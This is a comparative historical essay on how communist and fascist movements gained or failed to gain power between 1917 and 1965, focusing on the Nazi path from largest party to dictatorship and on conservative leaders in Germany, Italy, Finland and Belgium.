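The Hungarian Communists came to power in March 1919 without an insurrection. The Allies had demanded that Hungary withdraw its troops from more territory, and the government resigned rather than accept. The Social Democrats, hoping for Russian help, merged with the Communists, whose leader, Béla Kun, was in prison. Their soviet republic lasted 133 days. It lost peasant support by turning the large estates into state-run farms instead of dividing them up. The Romanian army defeated its troops and occupied Budapest.

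The Comintern blamed the fall of Béla Kun's government in Hungary on the Communists' merger with the Social Democrats, and used it to justify its strict conditions for membership. But a Communist party that had refused the merger would still have faced the Romanian army, and without the Social Democrats' far larger following. Hungary was also too small for Kun to retreat and keep fighting, as the Bolsheviks had done in Russia.

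The German Communist Party had about 350,000 members in March 1921, when the authorities sent armed police into a mining and industrial district where the party was strong. Encouraged by Kun, now a Comintern envoy, the party called for a general strike and armed resistance. Most workers ignored the call, and in some places Communists fought them at the factory gates. The rising collapsed within two weeks, and the party lost about half its members that year. Paul Levi, its former leader, publicly condemned the rising as a putsch, and the party expelled him. The Comintern accepted much of his criticism that summer but upheld his expulsion because he had broken discipline.

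Conditions looked better in 1923, when French troops occupied the Ruhr and German money became almost worthless. The Comintern planned a rising for October. The party leader, Heinrich Brandler, first asked a workers' conference in Chemnitz to support a general strike. The Social Democrats there refused, and he called off the rising. A few hundred Communists in Hamburg attacked police stations anyway, and the police defeated them within days. Despite the economic collapse, the army and police still functioned, and most organized workers still followed other leaders.

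### Indonesia

By 1965 the Indonesian Communist Party claimed about three million members, and its front organizations claimed many more. It had won 16 percent of the vote in 1955, and President Sukarno protected it, but it had no army. Its leaders wanted the government to arm workers and peasants, which the generals opposed.

On 1 October 1965 a group of Indonesian officers kidnapped and killed six army generals. General Suharto defeated them within about a day and blamed the Communist Party. Historians still dispute how far the party's leaders were involved, but ordinary members almost certainly knew nothing of the plan. Over the following months the army and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, including many who had never joined the party.

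The party's openness had helped it grow but also made its members easy to find. They lived at home, held public posts and had marched under the party's flag. A mass electoral party would have struggled to follow Lenin's advice to keep no lists. Central discipline may have made matters worse, because many members waited for instructions that never came. Civilians in religious and nationalist youth groups also took part in the killing.

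### What separated the outcomes

| Attempt | Members per 1,000 people | Party's armed force | Main opposing force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | about 2 | armed workers, sailors and sympathetic troops | an army that was falling apart | took and kept power |
| Hungary, 1919 | uncertain | a new Red Army | the Romanian army | fell after 133 days |
| Germany, 1921 | about 6 | scattered armed workers | loyal police and army | defeated |
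| Germany, 1923 | about 5 | small and poorly armed | loyal police and army | called off, except in Hamburg |
| China, 1927 | about 0.1 | mainly union militias and some sympathetic units | Chiang's army | nearly destroyed |
| China, 1949 | about 8 | an army of millions | a once larger army that had shrunk through defeats and defections | took and kept power |
| Indonesia, 1965 | about 30 | almost none | a largely united army | destroyed |

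The results track the balance of armed force much more closely than party size. The Indonesian party had about fifteen times as many members per head of population as the Bolsheviks had in October 1917, yet it suffered the worst defeat. Both victorious parties had troops on their side and faced a government that years of war had weakened. Having troops depended partly on organization, since the Chinese Communists had to build their army and keep it under party control. But the German Communists had no mutinous garrison on their side, and discipline could not supply one.

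Foreign help had mixed effects. Soviet backing got the Chinese party started and later gave it access to weapons, but Moscow's advice also contributed to disasters in China and Germany. In much of Eastern Europe after 1945, the Soviet army was decisive, so those communist governments are weak evidence that a small party can take power on its own.

A Leninist organization was neither sufficient nor necessary for taking power. Hungary's Communists entered government through a hurried merger, and Fidel Castro's guerrillas won in Cuba in 1959 without a Leninist party. There is a stronger case that such an organization helped movements survive defeat or govern after victory. After winning, Castro's movement merged with Cuba's older communist party, and by 1965 he had built a ruling Communist Party on the Soviet model.

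## Germany: the Nazis from largest party to dictatorship, 1930–1934

The German Communists' risings of the early 1920s failed because the army and police stayed loyal to the government, and a Nazi rising failed for the same reason. In November 1923 Adolf Hitler and about 2,000 followers marched through Munich, and the Bavarian police fired on them and ended the revolt. Hitler then sought office through elections, which he still aimed to abolish. Nine years later he became chancellor, and within weeks his party commanded most of the country's police.

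### How large the movement was

| Election | Nazi vote | Nazi seats | Social Democratic vote | Communist vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 | 29.8% | 10.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 | 24.5% | 13.1% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 of 608 | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| March 1933 (not free) | 43.9% | 288 of 647 | 18.3% | 12.3% |

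The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Hitler lost the presidential election of April 1932 with 37 percent of the vote, against 53 percent for the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, an 84-year-old field marshal. In November 1932 the party won two million fewer votes than it had in July.

Even so, the Nazi Party had a large following. Nearly 14 million people voted for it in July 1932. It had about 130,000 members in September 1930. By January 1933 it had 850,000, according to Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth's *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), about as many as the Social Democrats and nearly three times as many as the Communists. Party members made up about 1.3 percent of the population, compared with about 0.2 percent for the Bolsheviks in October 1917. The SA, the party's brown-shirted paramilitary force, grew from about 77,000 men in early 1931 to more than 400,000 in 1932, while the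 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000.

The Nazis were also strong enough to stop anyone else from governing through parliament. They and the Communists together won a majority of seats in both 1932 elections, with 319 of 608 in July and 296 of 584 in November. Neither party would support a democratic government, so chancellors depended on emergency decrees signed by Hindenburg.

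### Votes from the slump

Between 1928 and 1932 German unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. But the unemployed were more likely to vote for the Communists or Social Democrats than for the Nazis, so researchers have looked for other ways the slump helped Hitler.

Austerity is one possible cause of the Nazis' electoral rise. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) followed about a hundred cities through the four elections from 1930 to 1933 and compared each city with itself over time. Where spending fell by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), the Nazi vote was 0.42 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.68. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest effect. Across about a thousand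 districts, the Nazi vote also rose more where income tax rates rose more.

Cities whose economies were in worse shape might have cut spending more. To account for this, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used only the differences in spending that resulted from how much each city had depended on national transfers in 1929. This gave a somewhat larger but less precise estimate. They also found that austerity took votes mostly from Brüning's own party, the Catholic Centre. Those votes can't account for most of the Nazi gains, because the Centre's national share hardly changed, while the conservative and liberal parties lost far more and turnout rose.

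In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022) identified which firms had borrowed from the Danatbank, a large bank that collapsed in the banking crisis of summer 1931, and compared about 200 towns. Average incomes fell by 14 percent in the crisis, and by another 6 to 8 percentage points in towns that depended more on the bank. The Nazi vote also rose more in those towns. A second large bank failed and did similar damage to incomes, but in another version of the study, only exposure to the Danatbank, whose chairman was Jewish, strongly predicted Nazi voting. This suggests that hardship helped the Nazis most where their propaganda could blame it on Jews.

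Both studies compare places, so they show where the Nazis gained more, but not how many votes they would have won without the cuts or the bank failures. In late 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, eased austerity and the Nazi vote fell. This fits the argument that austerity helped the Nazis, but other things also changed that autumn.

### Members from the clubs

Voters angry with the government had several other nationalist parties to choose from. But the Nazis had branches in more than 1,000 places, and their members paid dues, organized social events and canvassed people they knew. Bernhard Rust, a regional leader, called personal canvassing the movement's most effective weapon and wanted branch leaders to assign members to canvass their own relatives and colleagues.

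Satyanath and colleagues tested whether this worked better in towns with a busy social life. They counted 22,127 clubs in 229 towns using local directories from the 1920s, then used a random sample of party cards to identify about 9,200 people from those towns who had joined between 1925 and January 1933. In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 in every 1,000 residents joined, compared with 28 in the other towns. Allowing for town size, religion and the share of manual workers, towns with one standard deviation more clubs had at least 15 percent faster entry into the party. Choirs, chess clubs and animal breeders' associations predicted entry as well as veterans' clubs did, so a taste for militarism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

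Local histories suggest how the Nazis recruited through clubs. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazis in 1929 and recruited many of his fellow gymnasts. Among party members in towns without a branch, those with four or more club or civic connections were 18 times as likely to start one as those with none. This is evidence against the old idea, which Hannah Arendt's work encouraged, that the Nazis recruited mainly lonely people with no ties to anyone.

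Clubs made a difference only where politics was already unstable. The link between clubs and joining the Nazi Party was strong in states whose governments kept changing, weak in Prussia, and absent in other stable states. Prussia, which contained about three fifths of the German population, had the same Social Democratic prime minister for most of the 1920s. Its police often banned Nazi meetings and, for long periods, stopped Hitler from speaking there.

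Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, dispute the research on clubs. The original study treated club life as a cause of Nazi recruitment on the grounds that many local club traditions dated from the democratic revolution of 1848, whose supporters had nothing in common with Hitler. Guinnane and Hoffman call such results fragile and think that lasting regional differences in politics and religion explain the pattern better. They make similar objections to a study that traced Nazi voting to pogroms during the Black Death, where they found that 14 of the 16 most unusual towns were in Bavaria. The original club study partly supports their case, since its estimated effect fell by about half when the researchers compared towns only within the same state. The Nazis certainly recruited through friends and clubs, but the overall scale is uncertain.

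In the newest research, economists used AI to digitize the cards of more than 10 million party members, far more than earlier studies covered, according to Harvard Gazette's *Who joined the Nazi Party* (2026). Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, found that new members tended to come from the same towns, workplaces and families as earlier ones. Once a few people in a town had joined, others often followed in waves. Granovetter's threshold model would predict this pattern, but friends may also join together simply because they read the same news.

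Early members were more often male and middle-class than other Germans. Later members were more like the general population, and the differences had narrowed considerably by the late 1930s, according to the Berlin School of Economics. By then the party had ruled for years and membership could help a career, so this part of the research is more useful for understanding life under the dictatorship than for understanding how Hitler gained power.

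### Campaigns and street fights

The Nazis campaigned all year, including in villages that other parties visited only before elections. In 1932 Hitler impressed contemporaries by flying around the country and often speaking in several cities a day. The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert later found that his speeches had little measurable effect on the vote, except perhaps in the presidential run-off. The routine work of the party's local branches may have mattered more.

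The SA guarded Nazi meetings, broke up those of other parties and fought the Communists for control of working-class streets. Many middle-class voters feared a Communist revolution, so the SA could look like protection even while it added to the disorder. But violence could also put voters off. In August 1932 SA men beat a Communist labourer to death in his home in the village of Potempa, and Hitler publicly supported the killers. The Nazis lost two million votes that November, though nobody can say how many they lost because of Potempa.

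The SA was less formidable when the state acted against it. Brüning's government banned it in April 1932, and its men put away their uniforms without a fight. Papen lifted the ban in June. Satyanath and colleagues mention a 1932 army war game which suggested that the SA had a good chance of defeating the regular army in a civil war. But the game also assumed a general strike and Communist unrest, so it did not test the SA alone.

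### Why the left stayed divided

In November 1932 the Social Democrats and Communists together won 37.3 percent of the vote and 221 seats, more than the Nazis. The two parties had strong reasons to distrust each other. In January 1919 a Social Democratic government had used right-wing volunteer troops against a Communist uprising, and the troops murdered the Communist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. On May Day 1929 Berlin's Social Democratic police chief enforced a ban on demonstrations, and the clashes killed 19 workers according to Satyanath and colleagues, or more than 30 by other counts.

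Isaiah Berlin had good grounds for blaming Moscow. From 1928 the Comintern told Communists to treat Social Democrats as "social fascists" and their main enemy. The German party obeyed even when this put it on the same side as the Nazis. In 1931 it supported a right-wing referendum to dissolve the Prussian parliament, and in November 1932 it helped the Nazis run a transport strike in Berlin.

The Social Democrats had their own reasons to avoid working with the Communists. They wanted to save the republic, while the Communists wanted to replace it with a Soviet Germany. The Social Democrats had also tolerated Brüning's cuts and backed Hindenburg for president, because they feared that the alternative was Hitler. The Communists, most of whose members were out of work, therefore held them partly responsible for the cuts.

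An alliance between the Social Democrats and the Communists would still have been well short of a majority in parliament. It might have been more useful in defending Prussia. The Prussian government lost its majority in April 1932, when the Nazis went from 6 seats to 162 of 423, and it stayed on as a caretaker. On 20 July Papen removed it by a decree that Hindenburg had signed. His pretext was a street battle in Altona, near Hamburg, that had killed 18 people. The Social Democratic ministers commanded the largest police force in Germany, but they went to court instead of ordering it to resist. The Communists called for a general strike, but hardly anyone joined.

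The ministers may have been right that they would lose. The army would have fought for Papen, and with millions unemployed, employers could easily have replaced strikers. But the Prussian police now answered to the national government, and therefore to whoever became chancellor next.

### From chancellor to the Enabling Act

On 30 January 1933, Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor after a bargain with conservative politicians. The appointment was legal, and conservatives held most cabinet posts. The Communists again called for a general strike, while the Social Democrats told their supporters to wait until Hitler broke the constitution. In early February, Hitler promised the generals that he would expand the army and keep it out of domestic fighting. This gave the army, the one force that could easily have removed him, little reason to do so.

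Hermann Göring, one of two Nazis in the cabinet besides Hitler, took charge of the Prussian police. He told officers to use their guns freely against enemies of the state, and enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary police, mostly from the SA and the SS, a smaller and more selective Nazi force. A Social Democrat who fought back against an SA man might now be resisting a policeman.

On 27 February 1933 the Reichstag, the parliament building, burned. The police caught a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and historians still argue over whether he acted alone. The government called the fire the start of a Communist revolution, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree under the constitution's emergency article. The decree suspended personal liberty, freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and the protection of homes and private letters. Hindenburg could have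 refused to sign. Parliament could have demanded the decree's repeal, but Hindenburg had already dissolved it at Hitler's request. Within days the police had arrested thousands of Communists without taking them before a judge.

The election of 5 March 1933 was lawful in form, but the police had shut down the Communist press and SA men attacked opponents throughout the campaign. The Nazis still won only 43.9 percent of the vote. They needed their conservative allies, the German National People's Party, who won 8 percent, to form a majority. Together the two parties held 340 of the 647 seats. Despite the intimidation, nearly five million people voted Communist and more than seven million voted Social Democratic.

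Over the next few days the Nazis took over the state governments they did not yet control, and with them the rest of the police. SA crowds surrounded public buildings, and the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, declared that the states could no longer keep order and sent commissioners to replace their governments. The Fire Decree allowed him to step in when a state failed to restore order, but his own party was causing the disorder. Bavaria's government considered resisting and asked the local army command for help, but Berlin told the soldiers to stay out.

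On 23 March the new parliament met in a Berlin opera house to vote on the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws for four years without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The bill needed the votes of two thirds of the deputies present. SA and SS men lined the building and the corridors. The government had barred all 81 Communist deputies and arrested many of them, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing, mostly because they were in custody or had fled. The bill passed by 444 votes to 94, with 109 deputies absent and only the Social Democrats voting against it.

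Even if all 109 absent deputies had attended and voted no, the bill would have passed with 444 of 647 votes, or 68.6 percent, just over the two-thirds it needed. The Centre Party's 73 deputies mattered more. Without their votes the bill would have had about 371, which was only 57 percent of the full house but 69 percent of those present. The Centre could therefore have defeated the bill alone in a full house, but with so many opponents absent it also needed the 19 deputies of its Bavarian sister party. The Nazis had also changed the rules so that a boycott could not easily deprive the session of a quorum.

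The government had weakened the remaining moderates by arresting other opponents. Some Centre deputies wanted to vote against the Enabling Act, but the majority feared worse violence and hoped Hitler would keep his promises to protect the Church. The council of the states approved the act by 66 votes to none. Nazi commissioners already controlled many of the state governments represented there.

### The end of organized opposition

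The trade unions had about four million members, far more than the SA. Union leaders tried to save their organizations by distancing themselves from the Social Democrats, and urged workers to attend the government's May Day celebrations. On 2 May 1933, the day after the celebrations, SA men and Nazi factory activists occupied union offices across the country and arrested officials, though no law authorized the raids. The unions had not prepared a mass strike, which was the only serious means of resistance left.

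The government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June 1933. The conservative German National People's Party, which had put Hitler within reach of a majority three months before, dissolved itself five days later, and the Centre followed on 5 July. Both did so after arrests, dismissals and threats. On 14 July the cabinet used its powers under the Enabling Act to make the Nazi Party the only legal party. In November the government offered voters a single list and reported that 92 percent had approved it.

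Hindenburg and the army could still have removed Hitler, and the SA gave them a reason to consider it. By early 1934 the SA had absorbed other veterans' groups and had several million men. Its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to become the core of a new national army, which the generals would not accept. Many SA men also felt they had done the fighting while others got the jobs.

Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 Hitler had Röhm and dozens of other SA leaders shot. The SS did most of the killing, and the army provided weapons and transport. The SS also murdered conservatives, including General Kurt von Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor. At least 85 people were killed without trial. On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law that declared the killings legal. The army accepted the murder of two of its own generals because the purge had removed the SA as a rival.

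Hindenburg died on 2 August. A law that the cabinet had passed the day before merged the presidency with the chancellorship, although the Enabling Act had expressly protected the president's powers. The day Hindenburg died, the army's commanders had every soldier swear obedience to Hitler personally. By the official count, about 90 percent of voters approved the merger in a plebiscite that month. Nobody could now legally dismiss Hitler, and any officer who wanted to remove him would have to break his oath.

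### What commitment contributed

Devoted members probably made the most difference while the party was small. Satyanath and colleagues estimate that party membership accounted for 86 percent of the link between a town's clubs and its Nazi vote in 1928, and 46 percent by 1933. The estimates rest on the same disputed data, but it makes sense that early activists mattered more than late ones. They kept branches going through years of poor results, so the party already had local members when the slump came.

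The Nazis' rivals had devoted members too. The Social Democrats had a similar number of members and a large republican defence league, and the Communists fought in the streets at least as readily as the SA did. But the Communists won fewer than half as many votes as the Nazis in July 1932, and many judges, officers and officials who despised both parties thought the Nazis could be useful.

Once Hitler was in office, he needed less commitment from most people. Civil servants who had never been Nazis carried out the new decrees, and so many people applied to join the party in the spring of 1933 that it stopped admitting members to keep out opportunists. The party still needed reliable men for the worst tasks. Bosshart and colleagues found that SS members remained younger, better educated and more fanatical than ordinary party members, though the study measured fanaticism crudely, by whether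 a man wore Nazi insignia in his membership photograph. In 1934 Hitler relied on the SS against the larger SA, whose millions of members included many recent recruits.

Police behaviour explains the Nazi takeover better than the SA's zeal does. In 1923 the police opened fire and the Nazi rising ended within minutes. The SA obeyed when the government banned it in April 1932. In 1933 the police fought on the SA's side or stood back, and within five months the Nazis had destroyed parties and unions with millions of members. The SA was much larger in 1933 than in 1923, but since the 1932 ban it had changed far less than the orders given to the police.

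## Conservative leaders who let extremists into government, and two countries that refused

The Nazis could give orders to the police in 1933 because conservatives had brought them into the government. DW's *Could Adolf Hitler's seizure of power have been prevented?* points out that President Hindenburg handed Hitler the chancellorship that January, although Germans often call it the *Machtergreifung*, or seizure of power. Italy's king had made Benito Mussolini, the leader of the Fascist Party, prime minister in much the same way in October 1922. Conservative leaders in Finland and Belgium also had the chance to ally with a far-right movement in the 1930s, but in the end they refused.

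### What the German conservatives wanted

By the winter of 1932 no chancellor could win a vote in parliament, so Hindenburg and the few people he listened to chose the government. They all wanted to keep the Social Democrats out and move power from parliament to the president, but they quarrelled over who should lead.

Franz von Papen, chancellor since June, proposed to dissolve parliament, postpone the next election beyond the constitution's sixty-day limit and rule with the army's backing. General Kurt von Schleicher, his defence minister, feared that a coup by a man with almost no supporters would start a civil war. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, a review of Henry Turner's history of that winter, Schleicher organized a cabinet mutiny and became chancellor in early December. Papen wanted revenge and a return to office, and Hindenburg still trusted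 him.

Schleicher wanted an authoritarian government with a popular following, which he hoped to get from the Nazis. He courted Gregor Strasser, who ran the Nazi party organization and was willing to serve under another chancellor. *Defending democracy* (Capoccia, 2001) describes this as an attempt to draw one wing of the party into government and isolate Hitler. Strasser resigned his party offices in December, but hardly anyone followed him.

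Alfred Hugenberg, a media owner who led the German National People's Party, wanted to run economic policy and protect farmers from imports. Hindenburg wanted a right-wing government that would spare him from ruling by decree, and he did not want to break the constitution openly. He detested Hitler and had twice refused to make him chancellor, but Hitler would accept no other post, according to HistoryNet.

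On 4 January 1933 Papen met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne, and over the following weeks he gave up his own claim to the chancellorship. With help from Hindenburg's son Oskar, he persuaded the president that conservative ministers could control Hitler. Schleicher meanwhile asked Hindenburg to dissolve parliament and postpone elections, much as Papen had proposed two months earlier. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January.

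Hindenburg had alternatives to appointing Hitler. If parliament voted Schleicher out, Hindenburg could have kept him on as a caretaker, since the Nazis and Communists might vote together against a chancellor but would never agree on a successor. He could also have called another election within the legal time limit. The historian Dan Diner told DW that the Nazis were "on the downswing" while the economy was recovering. Turner thought even military rule would have been far less destructive than Hitler's.

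None of these choices would have restored democratic government soon. The Nazis and Communists together still held a majority in parliament, and the other parties included Hugenberg's, which did not want to save the republic. Beck and Jones explain that historians have long argued over whether Hitler's appointment was an accident or the product of forces that nobody controlled. Parliamentary government had probably failed before January, but that failure did not make Hitler's appointment inevitable. Without Papen's efforts, Hindenburg would probably have refused a third time to appoint him.

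### Why the conservative ministers could not contain Hitler

In the new cabinet, Papen became vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia, and Hugenberg took the economy and agriculture ministries of both Germany and Prussia. Hindenburg himself chose the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg. *Hitler Becomes Chancellor (February 2, 1933)*, from German History in Documents and Images, quotes a New York Times report that described the cabinet as an ingenious device for keeping watch on Hitler. Zerback writes in *Triumph der Gewalt* that many people at the time saw only another change of chancellor.

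The conservatives had most of the posts, but Göring's command of the Prussian police and Frick's interior ministry mattered more in a struggle for power. Hugenberg's authority over economic matters such as tariffs gave him no power to arrest anyone. Papen was formally Göring's superior in Prussia but did not restrain him, and in April Göring took over his post. Blomberg, whom Hindenburg expected to keep the army out of politics, sympathized with the Nazis.

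The conservatives had a warning in the state of Thuringia. In 1930 the right-wing parties there made Frick interior minister, and he used the post to bring Nazis into the police.

Hitler also demanded new elections. The two governing parties had only about 42 percent of the seats, so he could argue that he needed a new parliament. Hugenberg was still objecting on the morning of 30 January, minutes before the cabinet was due to take its oath, but he gave way. Göring's police then supported Hitler during the campaign.

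Conservative ministers might still have used their majority in the cabinet to stop Hitler. But they too wanted to suppress the Communists and weaken parliament, so they approved the Reichstag Fire Decree and the Enabling Act. After the Enabling Act, Hitler no longer needed Hindenburg's signature to govern by decree, so the conservatives lost their main hold over him. By the time the Nazis turned on the conservative parties that summer, the conservatives had helped destroy most of their own possible allies.

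Hugenberg supposedly told the mayor of Leipzig that joining Hitler was the biggest mistake of his life, and Jones (1992) took the title *'The greatest stupidity of my life'* from that remark. *Worth pondering unfortunately* doubts the story, because Hugenberg was as convinced as Papen that he could steer Hitler.

### Italy: squads, landowners and the king

Mussolini's party was far smaller in parliament than Hitler's. It won no seats in 1919, when the Socialists became the largest party with 32 percent of the vote. The Socialists had opposed Italy's entry into the First World War, had joined the Comintern, and spoke openly of violent revolution. Strikers occupied factories across the country in September 1920, and in that year's local elections the number of towns under Socialist control rose from about 300 to 2,100.

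*War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Fascists recovered by attacking the Socialists. Armed squads formed in the cities and drove into the countryside to beat and kill labourers and union organizers. Landowners' associations and some local army depots gave them weapons. In February 1921 the prefect of Pavia, the government's representative there, reported that landowners were funding the Fascists in return for protection against strikes.

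Officials often rewarded the violence. In November 1920 the Fascists provoked fighting in Bologna that killed ten Socialists, and the prefect responded by dissolving the elected Socialist council. Squads elsewhere learned that they could remove a council by creating disorder. Frick used a similar method against the German states in March 1933.

In 1921 Italy's Liberal prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, put Fascist candidates on his electoral list. He hoped to use them against the Socialists, who had been weakened by violence and by the Communists' departure. The Fascists gained a respectable ally and entered parliament with about 35 of its 535 seats. The Socialists kept most of their seats, and Giolitti soon resigned.

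In late October 1922 about 25,000 Fascists gathered for a march on Rome. Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to declare martial law and use the army, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign the order. The marchers were badly armed, and most historians think the army could have stopped them. The king may have feared civil war, doubted his officers or worried that his cousin, who was friendly to the Fascists, would replace him. Facta resigned, and on 29 October the king asked Mussolini to form a government.

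Mussolini's coalition included Liberals, Catholics and only three other Fascist ministers, but he kept the interior ministry. Parliament approved the government by 306 votes to 116, with most of the support coming from other parties. Many of the same deputies helped him pass a law that gave two thirds of the seats to the leading list if it won at least a quarter of the vote. In 1924 the Fascist lists, which included prominent Liberals, won more than 65 percent of the vote in an election marred by violence. After Fascists murdered the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti, who had denounced that violence, Mussolini moved to open dictatorship.

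### Did fear of socialism create Fascism?

A simple comparison of towns cannot show whether fear of the Socialists drove people to the Fascists. A town with many Socialist voters might alarm its landowners, but it also has many people who would never vote Fascist. These effects could cancel out, and the raw correlation between the 1919 Socialist vote and the later Fascist vote is close to zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues avoided this problem by using deaths in the First World War. Towns that had lost more foot soldiers swung further towards the antiwar Socialists in 1919, and the losses were unrelated to the towns' earlier politics. So the researchers tested, across 5,775 municipalities, whether more Fascism followed where these deaths predicted a larger Socialist vote. The table gives their estimates of the effect of the Socialists' 15.6-point gain between 1913 and 1919.

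| Measure of Fascist strength | Average | Part linked to the Socialist gain |
|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Towns with a party branch, 1921 | 14.5% | 7.9 points |
| Fascist vote, 1921 | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| Fascist vote, 1924 | 61.9% | 8 points |

Fear of socialism therefore seems to explain most of the squads' violence but much less of the vote. The estimate for the 1921 vote is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. War deaths do not seem to have produced Fascists directly by making veterans or grieving families more nationalist. Towns with more deaths showed no clear rise in support for nationalist parties in 1919, and where the Socialists were weak, deaths did not predict Fascism.

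Most of the new Fascist voters of 1921 seem to have come from the Catholic and older right-wing parties. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that at most 46,000 of them were people the war had turned into Socialists, compared with up to 323,000 from those other parties. The Socialist threat raised Fascist support more where landowners were well organized and local elites were larger. This matches the prefects' reports that landowners paid for the squads.

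The study explains where Fascism grew, but not why the king appointed Mussolini. By October 1922 two years had passed since the factory occupations, and the Socialists had split and lost many of their town halls. If fear of revolution had been the only reason for tolerating the Fascists, the Liberals could have dropped them by then. The Liberals may have kept tolerating them because the squads now controlled much of northern Italy and removing them would have meant fighting.

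### Finland: the Mäntsälä rebellion

Finnish conservatives at first behaved much like the Italian Liberals. The Lapua Movement, which appeared in late 1929, kidnapped left-wing politicians and drove some of them to the Soviet border. Much of the establishment supported it, because Finland had fought a civil war against the Reds only eleven years earlier. In July 1930 more than 12,000 of the movement's supporters marched to Helsinki, and parliament soon passed the anti-communist laws they wanted. By 1931 the government had driven the Communists out of public life.

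Lapua then went after other opponents. In October 1930 its men kidnapped Kaarlo Juho Ståhlberg, Finland's first president, and the movement lost many supporters as a result. It still helped Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a fierce anti-Marxist, defeat Ståhlberg in the presidential election of 1931, by 151 electors to 149. Capoccia considers the Agrarians, the main centre party, crucial. They went along with Lapua until early 1931, then turned against it because, with the Communists gone, they no longer had a reason to put up with its violence.

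On 27 February 1932, about 400 armed members of the Civil Guard, a volunteer militia, used gunfire to break up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki. Lapua's national leaders joined them and demanded a new government. About 5,000 men took up arms across the country, and far more guardsmen might have followed.

Svinhufvud owed his office partly to the Lapua movement, but he used the emergency powers in the new anti-communist laws against it. The army's chief, Aarne Sihvo, backed him despite strong pressure from other officers. Svinhufvud promised on the radio that ordinary rebels who went home would escape punishment. That made leaving safer than staying, and the rebellion collapsed by 6 March without a battle. The courts imprisoned 52 people, and the government banned Lapua under laws that the movement itself had forced through parliament.

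Svinhufvud then tried to gather its supporters into a new, law-abiding patriotic movement. His allies lost control of it in less than a month, and it became a fascist party. It had considerable influence over the main conservative party for a time, but the other parties later isolated it.

### Belgium: the by-election of 1937

Léon Degrelle, a young Catholic publisher, founded the Rexist Party. It won 21 of 202 seats in May 1936, a few months after he broke with the Catholic Party. Nearly all its voters came from the Catholics, whom Degrelle accused of corruption. Flemish nationalists and Communists also did well, so parties opposed to the existing democracy held almost a quarter of the seats.

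Some Catholic politicians wanted an alliance with Rex, but their leaders instead joined the Socialists and Liberals in government. Talks had failed for a month before King Leopold III ended the deadlock by summoning the heads of the quarrelling factions. The Catholic leadership also reorganized the party, set up groups for young Catholics and gave Flemish members more say. But in December 1936 the party's Flemish wing reached an agreement in principle with the Flemish nationalists. Nothing came of it, partly because the bishops and the Christian trade unions opposed it.

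Degrelle planned to force a general election by doing well in a series of by-elections. He had a Rexist deputy in Brussels resign, along with all the deputy's substitutes, so he could stand for the seat in April 1937. The government banned such manoeuvres in future and put up the prime minister, Paul Van Zeeland, against him. Van Zeeland was a former central banker with a clean reputation, which made it hard for Degrelle to campaign against corrupt politicians. Every traditional party supported Van Zeeland, and even the Communists stood aside. Two days before the vote, the head of the Belgian Church told Catholics neither to vote for Degrelle nor to leave their ballots blank.

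Van Zeeland won about 76 percent of the vote and Degrelle 19. A scandal forced Van Zeeland out of office that autumn. A year earlier, this might have revived Rex, but the party fell to four seats in the 1939 general election.

### Four explanations compared

| | Germany, 1933 | Italy, 1922 | Finland, 1932 | Belgium, 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement's seats | 196 of 584 | about 35 of 535 | no party of its own | 21 of 202 |
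| Armed following | over 400,000 SA men | squads; about 25,000 marchers | about 5,000 rebels | no comparable force |
| Key moderate or conservative party | joined Hitler | had run with the Fascists | had turned against Lapua | joined the Socialists and Liberals |
| Head of state | appointed Hitler | refused martial law | used the army | pushed the parties to govern together |

The political scientist Juan Linz, in *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), blamed what he called semi-loyal politicians, who do not attack democracy themselves but excuse or use people who do. This description fits Giolitti, though Papen went further because he wanted to end parliamentary rule himself. It also fits the Finnish conservatives of 1930, who later changed course, so it helps identify the danger but does not explain which politicians will turn back in time.

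Capoccia's explanation centres on "border parties", the parties politically closest to the extremists and the first to lose voters to them. They can win those voters back by moving towards the extremists, or they can stay with the centre and give the government a majority strong enough to act. This accounts well for the Finnish Agrarians and the Belgian Catholics. It is less useful for Germany in January 1933, when all the parties between the Nazis and Communists together would have fallen short of a majority. The German border parties had made their important choices earlier, when Hugenberg's party moved to the far right after 1928 and the coalition with the Social Democrats broke up in 1930.

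Capoccia also stresses the role of the head of state. He is plainly right about all four cases, but his point is hard to turn into a prediction. Nobody could have inferred from Svinhufvud's politics that he would stop Lapua.

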